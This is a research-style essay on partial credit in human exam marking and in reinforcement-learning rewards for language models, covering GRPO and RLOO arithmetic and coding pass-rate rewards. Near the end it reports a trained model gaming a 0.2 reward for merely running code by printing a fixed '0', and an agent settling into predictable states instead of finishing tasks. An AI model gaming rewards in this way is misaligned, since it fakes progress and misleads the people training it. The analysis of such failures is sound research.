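The second concerns the problems. According to Kedlaya and colleagues, a Putnam problem is meant to take about half an hour and usually depends on one key idea. Finding that idea generally separates scores of 0 to 2 from scores of 8 to 10, and small errors separate an 8 from a 10. If only one step matters, few students will get halfway to a solution.

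Chen also wants a contestant's total to be roughly 7 times the number of problems solved. Otherwise, a student who solved one problem could lose to a student who solved none but earned partial credit on several. Capping unsolved problems at 2 points also makes the result depend less on how generous each rubric's author was.

Even small partial marks can decide a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists the marks of the six UK contestants. Four of them solved three problems each, counting one 6 as a solution. Three of the four finished on 22 points and got bronze medals. The fourth scored a 3 and two 1s on the other problems, finished on 26 and got silver, for which the boundary was 23.

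A marking scheme can leave the middle of the score range empty even when the quality of students' work is spread evenly. In one of Chen's examples, a hard geometry problem, the listed milestones add up to 4 points, but a student who reaches all of them has a perfect solution and gets 7. The score distributions partly depend on where graders place near misses on the scale, so they don't show that near misses are rare.

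The gap still leaves graders with hard decisions, but they all fall at one boundary and matter more there, since a doubtful Putnam solution may be worth either 2 or 8. In the 2017 session, a student asked how graders tell a 1 from a 9. Savitt, another former problem-setter, replied that a 9 is more or less a full solution with a small calculation error towards the end or a minor piece of justification missing. He admitted that he was not totally sure he had a satisfactory answer, even though he had been a grader.

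Sparse partial credit also gives little information about weaker contestants, as Samejima's formula would predict. The MAA table of ranks implies that 1,712 of the 4,329 participants in 2025 scored 0 and that the median score was 2 out of 120. Much of this is due to the difficulty of the problems. It is acceptable in a contest meant to find the best few hundred students, but a teacher couldn't use such scores to find out what the other four thousand had learned. Chen acknowledges the further objection that low scores discourage students, but worries that more generous marking would inflate scores.

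### How far examiners agree

Jonsson and Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics in 2007. They concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, specific to the topic, and accompanied by sample answers or training for the markers. They also concluded that a rubric alone does not make the judgments valid, since markers can agree on the wrong thing.

Agreement between examiners can vary widely within one question. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, had teaching assistants on a university course mark 30 students' answers to a proof question with five linked parts. One graduate and one undergraduate assistant marked each answer with the same rubric. They chose the same level of solution quality 97% and 100% of the time on the first two parts, 73% and 70% on the next two, and 93% on the last. When they disagreed, one of them had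 often missed an error.

Contests try to limit such differences by having a small team mark every answer to a given problem. The IMO also involves each country's leader, who has an interest in finding more marks for the team. According to the IMO's official description, the leader and the host's markers, called coordinators, must agree on every score. Disputes go to the head marker for that problem, then to the chief coordinator and finally to the jury of team leaders.

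In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, Chen, blogging as vEnhance (2025), describes marking problem 5 as a coordinator in 2024. In the problem, a snail must cross a grid of hidden monsters in as few attempts as possible. The marking scheme had about eleven items, but only two mattered for almost all scripts. Each gave a point for the idea behind one of the two cases. Most scripts got 0, 1 or 7. Chen spent several of his meetings explaining to team leaders exactly what the two items meant.

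The next year went less smoothly. IMO coordinators have to write their scheme before they see any scripts, and the team for problem 3 argued at length about a deduction that Chen thinks never came up. They had not planned for some near misses that did come up, such as a construction that was right except for one value of the function. At the USEMO, Chen tells rubric writers to try out a draft on real scripts first, and to have one person grade all the strange cases so that they are at least graded consistently.

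Standards for partial credit may differ between contests even when the markers within each contest agree. Chen describes the United States as traditionally among the least generous with partial credit, and the IMO as more generous. He attributes this partly to national culture, so the same unfinished proof can receive different scores in different countries even if no marker has made a mistake.

### What students do about it

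Experienced organisers also expect marking schemes to affect how students work, although the examples here don't measure that effect. UKMT tells candidates to try to finish whole questions instead of attempting many disconnected parts, which is good advice when fragments earn at most 4 out of 10. On a paper that gave marks for each technique separately, attempting many parts might earn more. Chen tells rubric writers to give a point for applying a theorem and drawing the right conclusion, but not for just mentioning it, because that would reward lists of buzzwords.

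Some courses restrict partial credit and let students try again. In *mastery testing*, students must reach a high standard on each unit, often 80% or more, and those who fall short get help and take another version of the test. Kulik, Kulik and Bangert-Drowns combined 108 controlled evaluations of mastery programmes in 1990. On average, the programmes raised exam performance by about half a standard deviation, enough to move a median student to around the 70th percentile, and weaker students seemed to gain more. But students could need more time, and self-paced versions often lowered the share of college students who completed the course.

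Those evaluations compared packages that combined high standards, extra help and repeated tests, so they don't show what restricting partial credit does alone. The retakes and the help may have produced most of the effect.

*Specifications grading*, which Linda Nilson popularised in a 2014 book, applies a similar idea to assignments. The teacher publishes detailed requirements and marks each piece of work as meeting them or not, with limited chances to revise. The SMART model, developed for engineering mechanics courses at Michigan State University, applies the idea to exams. Students keep most of the marks for a sound solution with a minor slip, but get little or nothing if the method is wrong, and they can take a further test. Its designers worried that students were collecting part marks by reproducing familiar steps without being able to solve the problems.

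Both approaches make more work for teachers, who have to write new questions and mark more scripts. They also make the distinction between a minor slip and a serious error matter more, as the Putnam does. A harsh zero does less harm when students can retake the test than it does on a single final exam, because a student who was one step away gets another chance to show it.

### Language models as markers

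In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) used six model configurations, including ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to grade 28 students' answers to a seven-question university exam in discrete mathematics. In early runs, the models often gave lower marks than the human graders had. The researchers then told the models, in a second prompt added to the first, to credit valid mathematical ideas even when the notation or presentation was imperfect, but not to infer reasoning that wasn't there.

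The more liberal prompt brought all six closer to the human marks. ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking's average error per question fell from 2.29 points to 1.87. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error on the exam total fell from 12.66 points to 8.00, which is still large because the human totals spanned only about 30 points. Even the best configurations matched the human mark exactly on 22% of answers.

If a marker is too harsh, raising its marks will usually reduce its average error, even if it judges the work no better. Correlation with the human marks is a useful check, because adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. On question 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.82 under the liberal prompt, so it also distinguished good answers from bad ones more as the humans did. But the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.08 on question 7, and from 0.58 to 0.34 on the exam total. These figures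 are rough, with only 28 students, but they don't suggest that generosity reliably improves a model's ranking of students. The human marks also contain errors, and the study had no second set of human marks to compare them with.

Mahinpei and colleagues also had a language model, o3-mini, mark their 30 proofs. It is a small OpenAI model from early 2025 that is now far behind the best. Two copies of the model each chose a rubric level, and a third picked the better of the two. Over all five parts, the model's ratings of solution quality matched the graduate assistants' ratings 67% of the time, while the two groups of assistants agreed with each other 87% of the time.

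The model often found a real mistake but graded the answer lower than the assistants did. Mahinpei and colleagues attribute this to the room for judgment about whether an error is "major" or "minor". The model also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different method from the instructor's solution.

The model and the graduate assistants disagreed most on the last part of the question. They agreed on every answer to the first part but on only 33% of answers to the last, although the assistants agreed with each other on 93% of those. The last part depended on earlier ones, so a marker had to decide how far to forgive a mistake carried forward. The model could see the earlier parts, but the study did not test separately whether it was denying follow-through credit. The demand for explicit steps could explain some of the difference.

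## What does a half mark change in the training update?

In training, the effect of half a mark depends on what else the policy wrote for the same prompt, unlike in an exam, where a mark means the same thing whatever the other candidates wrote.

### Eight answers to one problem

GRPO turns the reward of each answer in a rollout group into an advantage with this formula:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

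- A_i is the advantage of answer i, and r_i is its reward.
- μ (mu) is the average reward in the group.
- σ (sigma) is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. It is the square root of the average squared distance from μ.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a problem. One is correct, four are near misses and three are plainly wrong. Under a binary reward, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer's advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or 2.65. If the grader gives each near miss 0.5 instead, the average rises to 0.375, while the standard deviation happens to stay at 0.33.

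| Answer | Number in the group | Advantage, binary reward | Advantage, half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +2.65 | +1.89 |
| Near miss | 4 | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| Wrong | 3 | −0.38 | −1.13 |

Half credit encourages near misses, whereas the binary reward discourages them exactly as much as wrong answers. Each near miss gets a fifth of the correct answer's advantage, but the four near misses together receive 44% of the group's positive advantage.

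Some programs compute the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of answers, as *SPPO* (2026) does in its derivation. That would shrink every figure in the table by about 6% without changing its sign.

A near miss gets a positive advantage whenever its credit is higher than the average reward of the other answers. Here the other four answers, one correct and three wrong, average 0.25. With credit of 0.2, the update would still discourage the near misses, though less than it discourages the wrong answers.

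This comparison changes as the policy improves. If a later group has five correct answers, two near misses and one wrong answer, the six that aren't near misses average 0.83, and a near miss worth 0.5 gets an advantage of −0.71. The update now makes near misses less likely, although the same half mark made them more likely earlier in training. Supporters of partial credit hope for this sequence, but it depends on the policy finding enough correct answers to raise the average.

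### When every answer fails

Suppose the policy writes four near misses and four wrong answers. Under a binary reward, all eight score 0, so there is no update, as with the weaker policy on the jar problem.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often a group of answers gives no update. This happens when the answers are all correct or all incorrect. If each answer is correct with probability p, the probability of no update from a group of G answers is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, two thirds of groups of eight give no update. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no update in a typical step. With groups of 64, 17% still would.

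Some of those groups give no training signal because every answer is correct, and partial credit doesn't change that. It can help only in groups where every answer fails and some failures earn more credit than others. If all eight answers are near misses that earn the same credit, the group still gives no signal.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every answer gets the same score and samples other problems until it has enough groups with differing scores. This takes extra computation, and problems that the policy never solves still produce no update. Partial credit produces an update from some of those problems without extra samples.

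In the group of four near misses and four wrong answers, credit of 0.5 gives an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The near misses get an advantage of +1 and the wrong answers get −1. Credit of 0.1 gives an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. Any positive credit gives the same result, because the division cancels its size. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation fails for extremely small credits.)

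These are also the advantages that GRPO would compute for a group of four correct and four wrong answers under a binary reward. Similarly, a single near miss among seven wrong answers gets +2.65, the same as a single correct answer would. In groups with no correct answer, near misses therefore affect the update as much as correct answers would, even if a developer sets the credit at 0.1 to limit their influence.

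*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that the cancellation applies to any multiplier that all the rewards in a group share. It does not remove differences in the relative spacing of the rewards. If a grader gives failed answers 0.7, 0.4 and 0, dividing all three marks by ten leaves the advantages unchanged, but lowering only the 0.4 changes them.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes the same problem in training models to recommend items. An item's reward can be the share of people who named it. If 40 people responded and only one list in a group contains an item that anyone named, that list gets the same advantage whether one person named the item or all 40 did. In one setting, training with this reward and GRPO's division broke down after about 850 steps. In another, with a control on list length, it worked as well as a zero-or-one reward,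 so the amplification is not always harmful.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the cancellation more directly. The agent performed household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation where success earns 10 points and failure earns 0. Wang added a small reward at each step for becoming better at predicting what the agent would observe next. Among failed attempts, this small reward could supply most of the difference in scores. With the division in place, the agent learned to stay in situations it could predict perfectly, and its success rate fell to about zero. Multiplying the extra reward by 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1 made no consistent difference. For all three, the largest advantages were between 7 and 9, and the final success rate was 0% or 1%.

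When Wang removed only the division, the same model with the same extra reward succeeded 51.6% of the time. Ordinary GRPO without the extra reward reached 49.5%, and training with neither the division nor the extra reward reached 52.6%. Without the division, then, the extra reward did no harm, but it didn't help either. Most of these figures come from single runs. Accurate prediction also differs from a near miss, because an agent can get better at predicting without getting closer to succeeding at the task. The experiment is good evidence that a small coefficient offers little protection under GRPO, but weaker evidence about credit for answers that are close to correct.

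### Leaving out the division

RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, is an older method that *Back to Basics* (2024) adapted to language models. It compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the *other* answers in the group and stops there:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Here G is the number of answers in the group, and the sum runs over all of them except answer i. Bay and Yearick show that this equals the distance from the ordinary group average multiplied by G/(G − 1), which is 8/7 in a group of eight. The constant makes no practical difference because a developer can offset it by adjusting the size of the training step.

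The table compares the two methods on the group with one correct answer, four near misses and three wrong answers, and on the group with four near misses and four wrong answers.

| Group | Credit for a near miss | GRPO: correct, near miss, wrong | RLOO: correct, near miss, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct | 0 | +2.65, −0.38, −0.38 | +1.00, −0.14, −0.14 |
| One correct | 0.1 | +2.62, −0.24, −0.56 | +0.94, −0.09, −0.20 |
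| One correct | 0.5 | +1.89, +0.38, −1.13 | +0.71, +0.14, −0.43 |
| None correct | 0.1 | none, +1.00, −1.00 | none, +0.06, −0.06 |
| None correct | 0.5 | none, +1.00, −1.00 | none, +0.29, −0.29 |

RLOO and GRPO always give credit the same sign, because GRPO's division by a positive number can't change it. RLOO with half credit therefore encourages near misses just as GRPO does. Unlike GRPO, RLOO preserves the size of the credit, which affects how much one problem counts relative to the others in the same training batch.

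When both groups are in one batch and a near miss earns 0.1, we can compare their influence on the update by summing the absolute values of each group's advantages. Under GRPO, the total is 8.0 for the group with no correct answer and 5.2 for the group with one, so the all-failed group has more influence. Under RLOO, the totals are 0.46 and 1.89, so the all-failed group has about a quarter as much influence as the other.

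This difference may affect real training runs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* that partial credit sped up early training under GRPO, but the effect was weaker under RLOO. They suggest that GRPO's division may have amplified the credit for partly correct programs while fully correct ones were scarce.

Removing the division has a drawback, because the division also gives extra weight to problems the policy rarely solves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation favours questions whose answers vary little in correctness. Suppose the policy answers one problem correctly once in eight attempts and another four times in eight. Without the division, the harder problem's update has a bit under half the weight of the easier one's. With the division,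 it has about two thirds.

Bay and Yearick simulated the effect of the division on 6,000 problems with a binary reward. On the quarter of problems that were hardest at the start, GRPO raised the average success rate to 0.99, while the same method without the division reached 0.88 in the same number of steps. Their simulated policy consisted of a separate adjustable number for each problem, so the result shows how the arithmetic works over time but not how a language model would behave.

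Dividing by each group's standard deviation is therefore more useful when every positive reward marks a correct answer. If wrong answers can earn small amounts of credit, this division boosts a rare near miss as much as a rare success. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is a compromise that keeps small credits small relative to full marks. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* reports that training with fractional rewards kept improving with batch-level division, although dividing within each group gave better results for one small model.

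### A safe near miss or a risky attempt

Suppose a policy can either write a near miss that always earns a credit of c, or attempt a full solution that earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The attempt earns p on average, so it earns more than the near miss only if p is greater than c.

If a near miss earns half credit, a policy earns more on average by settling for one unless it can solve the problem more than half the time. If a near miss earns 0.1, trying for the full solution is better once the success rate exceeds 10%. Under a binary reward, a near miss earns nothing, so any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. The same rule applies to exam candidates with time for only one approach. Putnam graders usually give at most 2 out of 10 for an unsolved problem, so a candidate sure of 2 marks should try for a full solution if it has more than a 20% chance of earning full marks.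 The British Mathematical Olympiad's limit of 4 out of 10 raises that threshold to 40%.

The threshold is lower if a failed attempt can also earn credit. If the attempt ends in a near miss with probability q, it earns p + qc on average, which is more than the safe credit c when p is greater than c(1 − q). With half credit and a 60% chance of a near miss, the required success rate drops from 50% to 20%. In the jar problem, a policy that has written "48 sweets are not red" risks nothing by going on, as long as the grader still gives 0.4 for that line when the final fraction is wrong. Partial credit discourages attempts mainly when the policy has to give up the safe credit to try, for example when the full solution needs a different method.

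The same rule applied to the first group of eight. Half credit reinforced its near misses because 0.5 was higher than the other answers' success rate of 0.25.

Over many groups, GRPO's division can change how often an attempt must succeed before the update favours it. Suppose a near miss earns 0.1, an attempt succeeds 20% of the time, and the policy chooses each option half the time. One answer in ten is then a success, and 43% of groups of eight contain no success. In those groups, near misses typically get advantages of about +1. In groups with a success, near misses get negative advantages, but often small ones, such as the −0.24 in the table's example. Averaged over all possible groups, the update makes the near miss more likely, even though it earns half as much as an attempt on average. The attempt would have to succeed nearly 30% of the time for the average update to favour it, whereas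 under RLOO the threshold stays at 10%.

This analysis treats p as fixed, but a policy's success rate can rise with practice. A policy that learns to aim for near misses stops attempting full solutions, so it may never reach the success rate at which full attempts would have a higher expected reward than near misses.

### How a likely near miss crowds out a rare correct answer

Shang and colleagues at Princeton used a model simple enough to follow step by step to prove their result about policies that get stuck near a mediocre output.

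Their model has one prompt and a fixed list of possible outputs. Each output has an adjustable score, called a *logit*, and its probability is proportional to e raised to the power of that logit. Training continuously adjusts the logits to increase the average reward. In the simplest case, where the outputs have nothing in common, each logit changes at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage. The advantage here is the reward minus the average reward, with no division. The formula includes probability because an output affects training in proportion to how often the policy produces it.

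Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with five possible outputs. The best one earned 1, a near miss earned 0.8, and three bad ones earned −1. In one case the best output started with a probability of 5% and the near miss with 50%. The average reward was then 0, which gives these starting rates:

| Output | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Rate of change of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | +1 | +0.05 |
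| Near miss | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.40 |
| Each bad output | 0.15 | −1 | −1 | −0.15 |

The best output has the highest advantage, but the near miss's logit rises eight times as fast because the policy produces it ten times as often. An output becomes more likely only if its logit rises faster than the average logit, weighted by probability. The update raises the best output's logit at a rate of 0.05, but the average rises at 0.135, so the best output becomes less likely.

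As the near miss comes to make up most of the policy's outputs, the average reward rises towards 0.8 and the near miss's advantage shrinks towards zero. The best output still has an advantage of about 0.2, but the policy hardly ever writes it. If its probability has fallen to 0.1%, its logit rises at a rate of 0.0002, which is 250 times slower than at the start. In this case the policy does eventually shift to the best output, but only after a long period in which almost nothing changes.

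If the near miss earns −1, like the bad outputs, the average reward starts at −0.9. Only the best output has a positive advantage, so its probability rises from the beginning.

The simulations followed this pattern. When the near miss earned 0.8, the policy first concentrated on it and then stalled. When the near miss earned −1, the policy moved straight to the best output. Shang and colleagues also tried starting probabilities of 10% and 15% for the best output, and the delay was shorter when that probability was higher. They saw the same trends when the policy learned from sampled outputs instead of exact averages.

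Too little variation in the rewards at the start does not explain the stall. In the example, the rewards initially have a variance (the square of their standard deviation) of 0.82 with credit for the near miss and 0.19 without it. Razin and colleagues found earlier that training is slow when likely answers get nearly equal scores, which would therefore be a reason to give credit. The scores become nearly equal later, once the policy writes almost nothing except the near miss.

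The theorem compares how long the policy takes to get close to the maximum reward when the near miss earns the lowest reward and when it earns a middling one. In the first case, the time is at most a constant times 1/π, where π is the starting probability of the best output. In the second, it is at least another constant times (1/π)^(14/13). As π gets smaller, the difference between these times grows without limit. The proof shows that the best output keeps losing probability until the near miss has almost all of it, and then puts a lower limit on the time the policy needs to escape from that state.

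The ratio between the two bounds grows without limit, but slowly. Because 14/13 is only slightly more than 1, making the best output a million times rarer only about triples the ratio. The actual delay may be longer than the bound. The proof also needs an extreme starting point. With the simulation's rewards, the near miss must start with more than 90% of the probability and the best output with less than about one in a million. The simulations are useful partly because they show a stall under much milder conditions.

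### When near misses resemble correct answers

Unlike the outputs considered so far, real answers share words, methods and mistakes, so learning to write one can directly help or hurt another. Shang and colleagues represent this by giving each output a list of numbers describing its features. They measure the similarity of two outputs by the inner product of their lists (the sum of the products of matching entries). Raising one output's logit also raises the other's if the inner product is positive, and lowers it if the inner product is negative.

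If the near miss and the best output have a negative inner product, the stall gets worse because each update that encourages the near miss directly discourages the best output. Shang and colleagues proved that, for some starting points, the policy's average reward never exceeds the near miss's reward.

If the inner product is positive, encouraging the near miss also helps the best output. Shang and colleagues proved that, within a certain range of similarity, the long stall no longer occurs. When the two outputs are extremely similar, partial credit can be necessary, because giving the near miss a low reward also discourages the best output, and the policy never learns to write it reliably. In a simulation with the same rewards and starting probabilities of 5% and 50%, similarity alone determined whether the policy got stuck.

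In the jar problem, the answer with the slip probably has the useful kind of similarity. It begins with "64 − 16" and turns the result into a fraction, so encouraging it should also encourage most of the steps in the correct answer. The benefit of encouraging an unfinished answer is less clear. It has the correct first line but then stops, so encouraging it could make the policy more likely to stop there instead of continuing to 3/4.

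The effect of a half mark depends on how similar the near miss and the correct answers are in the policy's representation, which a grader can't see by reading the answers. Researchers can measure this similarity by making a small trial update and checking whether correct answers become more likely, as Li and colleagues did for computer programs.

### Two instructions at once

Shang and colleagues then tested whether the idea applies to a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B. They added the same two instructions to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the answer followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. They trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps, sampling 96 answers to each prompt.

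One pair of instructions told the model to start its response with a verb and to begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet. At the start of training, the model was much more likely to follow one instruction than the other. With partial credit, it learned only the easier one. With the binary reward, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Success depended on whether the model happened to write enough fully correct answers during training, and the outcome could vary even when the researchers fixed the random seed.

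Another pair asked for exactly 13 numbers and for each word to be on a new line. The model was about equally likely to follow either instruction at the start, and both kinds of reward worked well. The researchers saw similar contrasts between uneven and even pairs with two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct.

Uneven difficulty did not always cause a stall. In one uneven pair, the model had to use every standard punctuation mark and mention at least seven people from a list of names, and it learned both instructions with either partial credit or the binary reward. In another, it had to start with a verb and count from 10 to 50 while printing only multiples of 7. It learned both instructions with partial credit but not with the binary reward. Such failures often occurred when the model almost never followed both instructions at the start, so the binary reward had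 very few successes to reinforce.

| Instructions | Starting chances of following each | Partial credit | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with a verb; alphabetical words | uneven | learned only the easier one | learned both in about half of runs, neither in the rest |
| Exactly 13 numbers; each word on a new line | similar | learned both | learned both |
| All punctuation marks; seven names | uneven | learned both | learned both |
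| Start with a verb; multiples of 7 | uneven | learned both | failed |

Both pairs of instructions on which the two rewards gave different results included starting with a verb. Partial credit trapped the model when the other instruction concerned the alphabet, but not when it concerned multiples of 7, so the ease of one instruction is not enough to predict the outcome. A plausible explanation is that the multiples of 7 are the same short list every time, so once the model has written them in a few answers, the separate half mark for them can teach it to repeat them. Shang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

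The large number of samples probably helped the binary reward. If one answer in 200 follows both instructions, a group of 96 has a 38% chance of containing one, while a group of eight has a 4% chance. The binary reward might have failed more often with groups as small as those in the worked examples.

The researchers tried several pairs of instructions and reported those with representative behaviour. The results show that partial credit can trap a model or rescue one, but not how often either happens.

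The experiment also differs from the theory in ways that could affect the result. The theory covers a single prompt, a very simple policy and exact averages, while the language model learned from samples of many prompts at once. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the theory leaves out. This division amplifies half marks when no answer follows both instructions, which could make the trap worse, but it could also help a policy escape. In a group of seven near misses worth 0.8 and one correct answer, the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would among seven zeros, because the division removes the effect of the gap's size. The policy still has to write that correct answer, and if all eight are near misses there is no update. Repeating the experiment with RLOO and everything else unchanged would help separate the effect of the half marks from the effect of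 the division.

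## Should a program that passes most of its tests be rewarded?

Programming problems used for training usually come with a list of tests, each consisting of an input and the output that a correct program should produce. The grader runs the policy's program on every input and compares the results. It can then give a binary reward for passing every test, or a *pass-rate reward*:

$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

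Here K is the number of tests, and s_k is 1 if the program passes test k and 0 if it fails. A program that passes 16 of 20 tests gets 0.8.

Tests look like an ideal source of partial credit because the grader already runs them and nobody has to judge whether an error is major or minor. Tests are also plentiful. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) count an average of 96 per problem in CodeContests and 53 in TACO, two public collections of competition problems. When they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2025, with a binary reward, 60% to 70% of rollout groups typically gave no training signal. Rewarding the pass rate instead made such groups much rarer.

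A program's pass rate measures how often its output is right, which can differ from how close the program is to being correct. Suppose a problem asks whether a number is prime, and two of its ten tests use primes. A program that always prints "No" passes eight tests. A program that looks for divisors correctly but prints "Yes" and "No" the wrong way round passes none, although swapping the two words would fix it. The partial credit model assumes that higher scores go with more ability, and that assumption fails here.

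### A controlled comparison

Li and colleagues tested whether the pass rate is still good enough to train on. They trained three small open-weight models separately with each reward, keeping all other settings the same. They trained on 3,521 Python problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset and tested on 403 newer ones. Each run had 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem, or about 14 passes through the training problems and more than 220 attempts at each one.

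The table gives the results on the test problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single program passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 programs does.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
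| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

On pass@1, the two rewards performed about equally except on Qwen3-4B, where the binary reward was 2.2 points better. On pass@16, the binary reward was ahead in all four comparisons, by about two points. Two points is only eight problems, so this is weak evidence that rewarding the pass rate does harm. In the first comparison, for example, the binary run solved 15 test problems that the pass-rate run missed, and the pass-rate run solved 8 that the binary run missed. If the rewards were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The results are stronger evidence that rewarding the pass rate brings no large benefit.

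The early lead that the pass rate gave under GRPO disappeared as training went on.

The two runs also ended up solving nearly the same training problems. Both solved 2,650 at least once in 16 attempts and both failed on 774, so they agreed on 97%. Of the remaining 97 problems, one run alone solved 52 and the other alone solved 45. This counts against the main argument for partial credit. Each run failed on more than 800 problems, where a binary reward gives the least signal and the pass rate should help most, yet switching to the pass rate gained about 50 problems and lost about as many.

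Li and colleagues also tried two refinements with the DeepSeek model and GRPO. One gave more weight to harder tests, with difficulty estimated from how often three models passed each test. It reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16. The other used the pass rate for the first 256 steps and the binary reward for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as the binary reward alone, so the early lead from the pass rate did not last.

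### Where the updates pointed

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that programs tend to pass all the tests or none, which would make the pass rate almost binary. Among groups whose rewards were not all equal, 77.5% had at least three different rewards, and 47% of the programs in them scored strictly between 0 and 1.

They then checked whether the updates moved the policy towards correct programs. They took an early version of the policy from a pass-rate run and selected 392 problems for which all 16 of its programs had failed but a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, could write a correct program. For each problem, they made one small GRPO update using the 16 failed programs and measured whether the policy had become more likely to write DeepSeek-R1's program.

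On most problems, the probability barely changed. When the group also included a reworded copy of the correct program, the same kind of update raised the probability noticeably, whichever reward was used.

That second result is close to a best case, since the added program was almost the same as the one being measured. The measurement could also miss some progress, because a problem may have many correct programs and the policy could be moving towards a different one. Still, if failed programs with high pass rates generally helped the policy reach correct ones, we would expect a clearer effect over 392 problems.

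The researchers also made a separate update for each program in 20 of the groups. In many groups, some updates moved the policy towards the correct solution and others moved it away, so their effects largely cancelled out.

In one example, the problem gives a grid of whole numbers and asks, for each position, for the remainder when the product of all the *other* numbers is divided by 12345. One program multiplied the whole grid together and then divided by each number in turn. The full product of a large grid is enormous, so the program ran out of time, but it still passed 84% of the tests. Another program had a logical error and passed fewer tests, though Li and colleagues judged it more useful to learn from. The pass-rate reward encouraged the slow program and discouraged the one with the error. If programs like the slow one are common, they could also be the kind of mediocre output that,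 in Shang and colleagues' theorem, holds a policy back for a long time.

To see how common such cases are, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the correct one. They called a program helpful if it was close to the correct one and a small repair could plausibly fix it. They called it harmful if it used a different basic method, relied on guesswork that happened to suit the tests, or was too slow. Of the 392 problems, 318 had programs of both kinds. In 116 of those (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one.

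In 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), the update encouraged at least one harmful program while discouraging at least one helpful one. This is less bad than it sounds, because one misjudged program of each kind is enough for a problem to count. If a group had eight helpful and eight harmful programs, and the pass rate put each one on the correct side of the average 80% of the time, there would still be about a 69% chance of such a conflict. It is more informative that the best harmful program did better than the best helpful one in 36.5% of the 318 problems, though the best helpful program did at least as well in the rest. The pass rate is therefore noisy but still somewhat informative.

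The labels also depend on the judge. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with different instructions and with a second judge, GPT-5.4. The share of problems where a harmful program ranked first stayed between 29% and 37%. The share with conflicting updates varied much more, and was only 22% to 27% with GPT-5.4.

### Credit for programs that merely run

A policy can also learn to collect partial credit without trying to solve the problem. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write in less common programming languages, normally with a binary reward. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B to write Lua and gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without error but produced wrong output.

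The policy's reward from the 0.2 credit rose faster than its reward from full marks. In the programs the researchers inspected, the policy often presented a "draft" answer that did not address the problem, for instance one that printed a fixed string such as "0".

| Reward | LiveCodeBench problems in Lua | Held-out Codeforces problems in Lua |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| 0.2 for running, first run | 18.6% | 13.3% |
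| 0.2 for running, second run | 20.2% | 15.6% |

The difference on LiveCodeBench could partly be chance. While choosing their settings, the researchers made two other binary runs with the same group size and sampling temperature, and these scored 19.9% and 21.6%. The difference on the Codeforces problems, about 26 of 105 against 14 to 16, is harder to attribute to chance. Both runs with partial credit still did much better on LiveCodeBench than the untrained model, which scored 11%, so the policy learned some Lua as well as how to exploit the reward.

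The exploit made sense given the rewards. Printing "0" earns 0.2 every time, while a serious attempt earns 1 if it succeeds, 0 if it crashes and 0.2 otherwise. Serious attempts earn more on average only if they succeed more than a quarter as often as they crash. A model that is new to a programming language writes many programs that crash, and on a hard problem it may never write a correct one. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation, which amplifies the 0.2 in groups with no correct program.

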